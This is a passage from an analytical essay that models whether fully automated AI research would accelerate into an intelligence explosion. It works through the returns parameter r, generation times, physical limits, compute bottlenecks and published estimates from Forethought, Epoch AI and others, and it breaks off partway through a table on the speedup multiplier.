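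1. Suppose each researcher improves the software by an amount δ every month. If researchers never got in each other's way, L of them would improve it by δ × L.
2. In practice they duplicate each other's work, so we replace L with L^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. If λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by only 52%.
3. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves. We multiply by A^(1−β), where a higher β (beta) means that difficulty rises faster. If β = 0, the same staff could improve the software by the same percentage every month for ever. If β = 0.5, each doubling of the software cuts that percentage by 29%.

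The result is

monthly improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate:

percentage growth = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed staff, growth slows because A keeps rising while L stays constant. To hold growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of labour supports r = λ/β doublings of software. (When labour grows exponentially, cumulative labour doubles as often as the current workforce, so we can count either.) Jones attributed steady technological progress to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the number of researchers.

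Now let AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into the last equation gives

percentage growth = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, only A changes. Better software adds researchers but also makes the next idea harder to find, and r = λ/β measures the first effect relative to the second. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, in which case each improvement in software raises the growth rate and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate.

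Buying more chips once raises C and makes progress faster at every level of A, but it doesn't change whether progress accelerates.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a different r from Forethought's. In the unit version of the equation, automation gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r. Both numbers cross 1 when λ = β, but they are otherwise unequal.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | Each software doubling, compared with the last |
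|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3% shorter |

The last two rows have the same r but accelerate at different rates. Forethought's r is easier to estimate from history than Ord's exponent, because it is roughly the past growth rate of software divided by the past growth rate of research inputs. Ord's exponent determines how quickly the doubling times shorten. Someone who knows only that r is 1.2 can tell that progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

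### From doublings of software to capability increments

A step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently taken a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or about ten doublings. With a fixed stock of chips, all ten have to come from better software, so small changes in how long each doubling takes add up over a step. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the pace has doubled. If the first doubling after full automation takes three months, the first step takes 22 months and the next three take 11, 6 and 3 months.

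This calculation assumes that each thousandfold rise in effective compute produces the same increment, that r stays at 1.2, and that the equation treats labour correctly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. With λ = 0.6, about 2,150 students would match a researcher who moves the field a hundred times as fast as one student does, which few people who have managed a research group would believe.

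Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also criticises the model's assumption that a laboratory can usefully split its research among any number of workers. If adding researchers stopped helping beyond some number, λ would fall towards zero at that point. Software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last, however many copies the chips could run.

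Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the model's omission of intelligence. AI systems can always make their successors smarter as well as cheaper to run, and the best strategy presumably combines the two, so a model that counts only extra labour is something of a lower bound. That seems right only if extra copies contribute roughly as much as the equation assumes. If they contribute much less, an explosion would have to come from better researchers, and Ord admits that the lack of a model for this remains an important gap.

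### Adding loops together

A software loop with r slightly below 1 could still be part of an accelerating process. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far doubles software quality 0.8 times and, once AI systems also do chip research, doubles chip quality 0.3 times. Software and chips both multiply the AI workforce, so the workforce doubles 1.1 times and progress accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone. Davidson and colleagues therefore add the r values of all the loops in operation. The combined process starts more slowly because new chips take many months to reach data centres.

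*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. It also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

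In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors causes the model to reach infinity within six years. The infinity isn't a forecast, but the result requires notably little automation outside software. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding because the tasks that hold research back are likely to be hard to automate.

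Loops can also combine across companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the number of people that one infected person infects. It equals the boost that a small gain in AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In Burtsev's terms, the research equation's λ is the boost and its β is the hardening, so the reproduction number is r.

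Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the industry is above the threshold although no single laboratory is. An estimate of r from one company's internal records could miss this. Burtsev notes that current evaluations do not measure how much a gain in AI research ability speeds up later research, within one company or between several.

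### Generation time

The derivation treats the loop as continuous, as if every improvement in software immediately produced more research. In reality, a company has to find the improvements, train a new system and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one turn of the loop takes the generation time.

Whether feedback is continuous or comes in steps can matter a lot. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the feedback is continuous, capability reaches infinity after exactly one year. If it comes in yearly steps, capability goes from 1 to 2 in the first year and then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential because it eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability is finite at every date. Capability stays finite however large the finite gain per step, as long as only finitely many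 steps fit into the time available.

Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if two conditions hold. Capability must grow without limit as the number of steps increases, and infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time. The second condition is much harder to meet.

| Length of successive loops | Time for 10 loops | Time for 100 loops | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
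| 12 months each | 10 years | 100 years | never |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months (12 divided by the loop's number) | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | never |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 6.5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Each half as long as the last | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

In the second row, the loops shrink towards zero too slowly for any gain per loop, however large, to reach infinity. In the last two rows, a fixed gain per loop is enough.

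The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires every part of the loop to speed up, including chip manufacturing. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per generation can get arbitrarily close to zero.

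So if the loop has a minimum length, growth can be super-exponential but can't reach infinity in a finite time. This corrects models in which it does so whenever r is above 1, but it makes much less difference to whether the next few increments accelerate. The table below repeats the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and adds a version in which a new AI system arrives every three months and does all the research until its successor is ready. In both versions, software doubles in the first three months.

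| GPT-sized increment | Continuous feedback | A new system every three months |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22 months | 24 months |
| Second | 11 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 6 months |

The fixed generation time delays the fourth increment by about a year, but every increment still takes less time than the one before. By the end, each new system's software is a more than thirtyfold improvement on its predecessor's.

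Burtsev derives a cap on this kind of growth. A small extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, a head start measured in orders of magnitude grows by at most 20% every three months, or about twofold a year. More chips can bring a company closer to the cap, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise it.

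Training a leading model takes about three months, but Davidson and colleagues note that a company could build and test some improvements to an already trained model in a day. They cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind are worth a 5- to 30-fold rise in effective compute, which is between a quarter and a half of a GPT-sized increment. Ord expects the fastest cycles to stop producing gains soon. An AI system can rewrite the tools and prompts around itself in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model stays the same. More efficient training could also shorten the longer cycle, if a company uses the savings to train models faster instead of making them better.

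### What measurements can show

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year and stays finite at every later date. But anyone who assumed the standard equation would conclude from the first three months that the measure would reach infinity by some date.

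Because a singularity depends on the entire future of the process, whether r is above or below 1 over the range we can observe does not settle whether an explosion is under way. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, but would also look at whether returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

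Most people who ask whether progress would keep accelerating want to know about the next two or three increments, and local evidence is more useful for that. If r is well above 1 and isn't falling quickly, the next increment should take less time than the last, whatever happens in the long run. But published estimates are far too rough to distinguish an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1, and those values imply opposite answers.

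We also can't tell from speed alone which side of the threshold we are on. In Burtsev's model, spending and human effort can drive fast progress below the threshold, and a loop just above it can amplify so slowly that nobody notices.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, if each loop still multiplies capability by the same factor. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

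To illustrate how long the acceleration might last, suppose each loop doubles software efficiency and takes four months at human speed, so that a GPT-sized increment takes ten loops, or 40 months. If each loop is then 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month, the next increment takes 26 months, the one after that 11, and each later one 10, until progress nears the ceiling. Progress ends up four times as fast, and nearly all of the acceleration happens within two increments.

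On this path, much of the acceleration comes while AI systems are still taking over the research. Someone who starts measuring at full automation might see a high, steady pace with very little acceleration. The steady phase depends on each loop multiplying capability by a constant factor, as happens in the research equation when r is exactly 1 and the loops have a fixed length. If r is above 1, the gain per loop keeps growing, and progress accelerates even at the floor, as in the example with a new system every three months. Ord calls the constant factor "quite plausible" but doesn't derive it from data.

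Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so eventually in the machine-speed phase. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take about ten days, instead of the three years it took at tenfold annual growth. They present this as a theoretical limit, which would require either improvements that need no new training run or training runs far shorter than today's.

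### What stops the acceleration

A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of those must be the best, so software progress on those chips has a limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning.

A person's brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which puts its training at about 10^29 operations. If one of its operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, and the finished system is about as capable as a person, then software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. The brain is also unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from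 is poor material, and evolution had to build the brain from living cells. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, for a total of 9 to 15. If each GPT-sized increment takes three orders of magnitude, the midpoint of 12 leaves room for four increments.

| Source of progress | Room for growth in effective compute | GPT-sized increments |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | 4 |
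| Chip technology | about 6 | 2 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | nearly 2 |
| Chip production, with all the sun's energy | about 9 more | 3 |

The chip figures have a firmer basis in physics. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which limits ordinary chips to roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about six orders of magnitude above today's level, but Forethought expects the current kind of chip to achieve only about two of them.

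The software figure is much less certain because it depends heavily on the assumed 10^29 operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. If the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^27, the gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint falls from 12 to 10. Software improvements made before full automation leave less room for an explosion afterwards.

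Progress could also stall well before the physical limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and slow growth in either may slow software progress. Ord adds that neural networks in general may be far from the best use of a chip, and that training data contain little about many subjects, especially those that people don't put into words. Forethought's estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

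Acceleration should end before progress does. As software nears its limit, improvements become harder to find and r falls. Once r drops below 1, each increment takes longer than the last. In Burtsev's simplest model of a limit, if the boost from better AI stays constant, r is proportional to the distance left, measured in orders of magnitude. An r that starts at 2 therefore reaches 1 halfway to the limit.

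| r at full automation | Orders of magnitude before acceleration ends (of 12) | GPT-sized increments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.7 |

If returns fall in this way and r starts at 1.2, acceleration would end before the first GPT-sized increment was complete, so the earlier example, in which four increments took 22, 11, 6 and 3 months, greatly overstates the acceleration. Returns could instead hold steady for most of the distance to the limit and then drop sharply, and Burtsev notes that a major scientific advance could move the limit. But when r is only slightly above 1, even a small decline would end acceleration, and this could happen well before progress had covered the twelve orders of magnitude available.

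## Estimating the returns to AI research

Most published estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 4, and most of their error ranges include 1. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. The estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, but r is supposed to describe research on a fixed stock of chips. Much of the disagreement is about how far to lower the estimates to correct for that difference.

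### Dividing one growth rate by another

Estimating r requires historical data on software improvement and research effort in the same field. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Software efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers.

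With more data, one can fit the research equation itself and get an error range. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*, written while they worked at Epoch AI.

| Field | Measure of software progress | Measure of research effort | Fitted estimate (90% range) | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Computation for a given accuracy | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.45 |
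| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for a given performance | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | Computation for a given problem | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | Computation for a given problem | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| Chess | Playing strength, converted into computation saved | Tests run per day | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.1) | 2.4 |

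SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

A field can have a high r even if it progresses slowly. Image recognition improved more than two and a half times as fast as SAT solvers, whose efficiency doubled every two years. But the number of people writing about SAT solvers grew by only about 9% a year, so each doubling of effort came with much more progress than in image recognition.

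For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues estimated r from a single average growth rate and a deliberately vague starting assumption, that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. One growth rate isn't enough to test whether the equation describes the field.

Chess has far better data than the other four fields. The chess engine Stockfish became 55% more efficient a year between 2013 and 2024, while its developers ran 23% more tests a year, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. Fitting the equation to more than 250 measurements is a better method, and it gives 0.8, which implies slowing rather than accelerating progress. The other fields have too little data to show whether their simple ratios are equally misleading.

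Long records don't guarantee a good estimate either. The same study used 66 years of data on the American economy, but the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The study could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

Other models reuse these numbers, so their agreement on values a little above 1 is not independent confirmation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, takes its default value of 1.25 from them, and Forethought starts from the figure for image recognition.

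### Whether the ratio is r or R

Computing power grew along with the number of researchers in these fields. Dividing by researchers alone gives them the credit for whatever the extra experiments contributed. If labour and experimental compute each make up half of the inputs to research, then in steady growth

simple ratio = R × (½ + ½ × growth rate of compute / growth rate of labour)

If compute and labour grew equally fast, the ratio measures R, and r is half the ratio. If compute grew twice as fast as labour, the ratio is 1.5 times R, and r is a third of the ratio. The ratio of 1.45 for image recognition would mean an r of about 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In either case, progress with fixed computing power would slow down.

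The chess estimate is also closer to R. Each test needs someone to propose a change and a computer to play the games, so the number of tests reflects both inputs.

This correction assumes that the extra compute really did speed up research. If it didn't, the ratio is a fair estimate of r.

### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought in August 2025, started from image recognition and made five adjustments.

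| Adjustment | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows smarter models: × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining add to the gains: × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore: × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software improves up to 2030: − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first and largest adjustment is for gains in capability. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model, and one copy of it may contribute more to research than two copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling effective training compute is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. As a check, they also estimated r without gains in capability, counting only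 reductions in the compute needed to run a model, and got 1 to 2.

The factor of 9/16 comes from two conflicting estimates for the same field. OpenAI measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy and found that it halved every 16 months, not every nine. Davidson and Houlden used the slower rate as a guide to progress without growing hardware, because researchers would then have no new scales at which to find easy improvements.

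For the last step, they assumed that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches that limit. An r of 1.7 then falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of improvement, and they expected about three orders of magnitude by 2030.

The cut from 4 to 3 for experimental compute looks small, because labour makes up only half of the inputs in Forethought's own model. If the historical figure is R, that step should halve it to 2, and the remaining steps would then give 1.1 and finally 0.8. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as big as the leading training runs. Those runs grew along with the total supply of compute, so researchers could not run more such experiments each year. Compute may therefore have contributed less to past progress than its growth suggests.

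The range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 1.2 by three. Davidson and Houlden treat equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate follows from those choices. Centring the same threefold range on 0.8 would lower the chance to 40%.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had reached a similar conclusion five months earlier using a rougher method. Besides Epoch AI's five fields, it used a survey of algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of 4.

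Eth and Davidson thought that post-training improvements and gains in capability could each raise estimates based on efficiency by up to a factor of two. They estimated from the historical evidence that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, which has a geometric mean of 1, for the case where hardware is fixed. The low end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the high end applies if better prompts and better tools around a model can produce large gains.

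### Whether research labour can replace compute

Suppose a company has a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. The researchers can think harder about which experiments to run, but they have to share the same computers. How much their extra thought helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. As it rises, labour can replace more of the missing compute.

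Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived what an explosion from software alone would require at each value.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | R is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find, even a fixed group of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Its central values imply an R of 2.4, so with a higher elasticity the forecast would be well above the threshold.

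Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the mix of labour and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company should switch heavily towards compute when chips become cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2.58, for example, a company uses six times as much compute per worker when wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of zero, the mix does not change.

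They estimated this in two ways. One measures research compute directly. The other counts the experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. If training compute grows tenfold, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many of these experiments.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
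|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same history implies either that labour can easily replace compute or that labour can't replace compute at all, depending on what we count as the input.

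The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the least reliable, because companies rarely disclose them. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

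The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar to their main result, but under their own conditions a true value of 0.89 would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find.

An elasticity slightly below 1 can still leave room for a great deal of progress. If labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 when the elasticity is 0.5, by 16 when it is 0.8 and by 512 when it is 0.9. Acceleration ends much earlier, because r is R times labour's share of the inputs, and that share shrinks as labour becomes abundant. With an R of 2.4 and an elasticity of 0.8, r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 once labour has roughly quadrupled, which takes two doublings of software. With an elasticity of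 0.9, it takes between four and five doublings. If automation has just multiplied research labour a hundredfold, r starts below 1 in both cases.

People who doubt the bottleneck point out that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, as Forethought notes. The compute for one full training run is enough for a thousand experiments of that size. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the number of experiments only once. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

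The benefit of more efficient software also depends on how large experiments need to be. If a better method made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. That would help a lot if those experiments were still informative. It would help much less if researchers needed to test ideas near the frontier, because the method would also make the leading models more capable, and a full-sized run would take as much compute as before.

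The case for easy substitution seems strongest for work that needs little compute, such as finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping failed runs early and improving the tools around a finished model. It is weakest for new pretraining methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. It recommends that governments collect figures on how companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the crudest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

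### Gains that need growing compute, and the 2026 estimate

Even if researchers could run enough experiments, past software gains might overstate the gains they could find on a fixed stock of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year.

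*Efficiency vs Capability* pools this figure with three others to make its own estimate of r, which it divides into two parts. One part, efficiency returns, measures how quickly it gets cheaper to run AI on research tasks it can already do. To estimate it, the paper divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), and gets 1.07 with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The result depends heavily on which efficiency figure it uses.

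| Efficiency gain used | Per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The last row is not part of the paper's estimate. The 80% range around Epoch AI's guess would by itself put r anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5.

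Gundlach's result doesn't justify an r as low as 0.1, which would make an explosion from software alone practically impossible. The experiments show that past innovations were worth more on bigger computers, but not that researchers who already have very big computers would stop finding innovations that work well on them. The comparison also runs from 2012 to 2023, and Davidson thinks such long comparisons distort the most. Some reduction in r is warranted, and the cut of nearly half in Forethought's calculation is one reasonable guess, though no one has measured it on a large, fixed stock of chips.

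The other part of the estimate, capability returns, measures how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people. The paper infers this from METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks, which suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. It puts capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and they do in 49% of simulations that draw every input from its range. The paper warns against reading this as a probability. It also leaves out compute for experiments, and including that bottleneck could only make the result less favourable to an explosion.

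Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced higher estimates in 2025. The same paper lists their central values as 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for image recognition (range 0.7 to 2.1). The language model estimate is one of the few whose whole range lies above 1, and it covers the most relevant kind of software. But it comes from a period when compute was growing fast, and if half of the 1.9 is due to compute, r falls to just under 1.

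### Adding the chip loops

If AI systems also improve and build chips, compute is no longer fixed and acceleration is more likely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the odds of acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. They gave 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

The high odds for chips have some historical support. Forethought cites earlier work by Davidson in which each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. These figures may be too high. They also count spending on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so they are closer to R than to r.

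The combined estimate of 75% makes sense only if the loops tend to succeed or fail together, for example because the research equation itself might be wrong. If software and chip technology were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would accelerate, and the combined chance could be higher, because the two together could accelerate even when neither would alone.

These are subjective odds that progress would accelerate after full automation. They don't cover how likely full automation is, how fast progress would be or how long it would keep accelerating. Chip production has the best odds of the three but is also the slowest, so someone could accept the 90% estimate and still expect very little acceleration in the first two years.

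### How far an error in r moves the forecast

In Forethought's simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. The central value of p is 0.3, which is λ (0.6) times labour's share of the inputs (0.5). With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. In earlier examples with the same r, the reduction was 7% because they left out experimental compute.

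The table again counts ten doublings of software as one increment. It assumes that the first increment takes 12 months and that r stays constant.

| r | Second increment | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48 months | 16 years | 64 years |
| 0.9 | 15 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
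| 2.4 | 3.6 months | 1.1 months | 10 days |

No published study can distinguish an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.2, but the fourth increment takes almost six times as long at 0.9 as at 1.2. The error from using the wrong r builds up gradually. If the first *doubling* takes equally long in both cases, the first increment takes only about 30% longer at 0.9. Forecasts for the first increment therefore depend less on r than on how fast research is going when the loop starts.

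The starting value of r also affects how long acceleration lasts, since r falls as software approaches its limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. In Forethought's formula, a tenfold rise takes 23 doublings of software if r stays at 1.9 and 66 if it stays at 1.2. At Forethought's central estimate, r would have fallen below 1 long before the 66th doubling, and the pace would never come close to a tenfold rise.

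## Sizing the one-time speedup from automation

If r is below 1, automated research can't keep accelerating indefinitely, but it could still be several times as fast as research by people. How much faster depends largely on computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, automation brings a burst of progress that fades, but if the stock grows exponentially, the pace settles at a higher level for as long as that growth lasts.

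### Deriving the multiplier

Suppose a company's research labour and computing power both double every six months. Suppose also that labour and experimental compute have equal shares in research and that r is two thirds, so R is four thirds. Davidson and colleagues define such ratios so that when inputs grow exponentially, output grows at the ratio times the inputs' growth rate. Each doubling of labour therefore brings two thirds of a doubling of software, and so does each doubling of experimental compute. Together, they double software 1⅓ times every six months, or once every 4.5 months.

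If AI systems do all the research while computing power keeps doubling every six months, research labour grows because more chips run more copies of the AI researchers and bigger training runs make each copy better. If these effects together double research labour twice for each doubling of compute, then before any feedback, software doubles 2/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 times every six months.

Those two doublings of software also double the AI workforce twice more, which brings another 1⅓ doublings of software. These enlarge the workforce again and bring 8/9 of a doubling, and so on. Each round is two thirds as large as the one before:

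2 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 2 × 3 = 6

Software now doubles six times every six months, or once a month. The sum in brackets is the multiplier, and for any r below 1 it equals

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The formula uses r rather than R because the loop runs only through labour. Better software supplies more researchers but not more chips for their experiments.

| r | Multiplier |
|---|---|
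| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

A small error in r changes the sum far more when r is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. When r is 1, the sum has no limit, so the pace never levels off.

### Davidson's two estimates

The numbers in this example come from a 2026 calculation by Tom Davidson. Software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast, with a factor of 1.5 from faster growth in labour and a factor of 3 from the feedback loop. If software and growing compute each supplied half of AI progress before, speeding up only the software half makes overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.75 times as fast. Davidson noted that an r of two thirds is fairly close to 1. With r at 0.5, software progress becomes three times as fast and overall progress twice as fast.

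Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* later turned this into a tool with separate settings for the growth of human research staff, the growth of compute, labour's share of research, and how much each AI researcher improves with extra training compute. His quick best guesses gave a 3.3-fold speedup in software and about 2.1-fold overall. An r of about 0.55, with the other numbers from the first example, would give the same result. Nobody can measure r precisely enough to tell 0.55 from 0.67, so the two estimates agree about as well as we could expect.

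Both assume that computing power keeps growing as fast as it does now. In steady growth, the pace of software progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If, after automation, compute in the example doubled every year instead of every six months, software would double every two months, and the speedup would fall from 4.5 to 2.25.

### How long the pace takes to settle

The pace of progress takes time to reach the level given by the multiplier. We can use the research equation to estimate roughly how long, if we assume, as Forethought's simulation does, that doubling parallel labour raises the pace of research by about 23%. The table gives the pace of software progress as a multiple of the pace before automation, with r at two thirds. In two of the columns, automation makes research ten times as fast overnight, and in the last, AI takes over without any jump.

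| Years after full automation | Fixed compute, tenfold jump | Growing compute, tenfold jump | Growing compute, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
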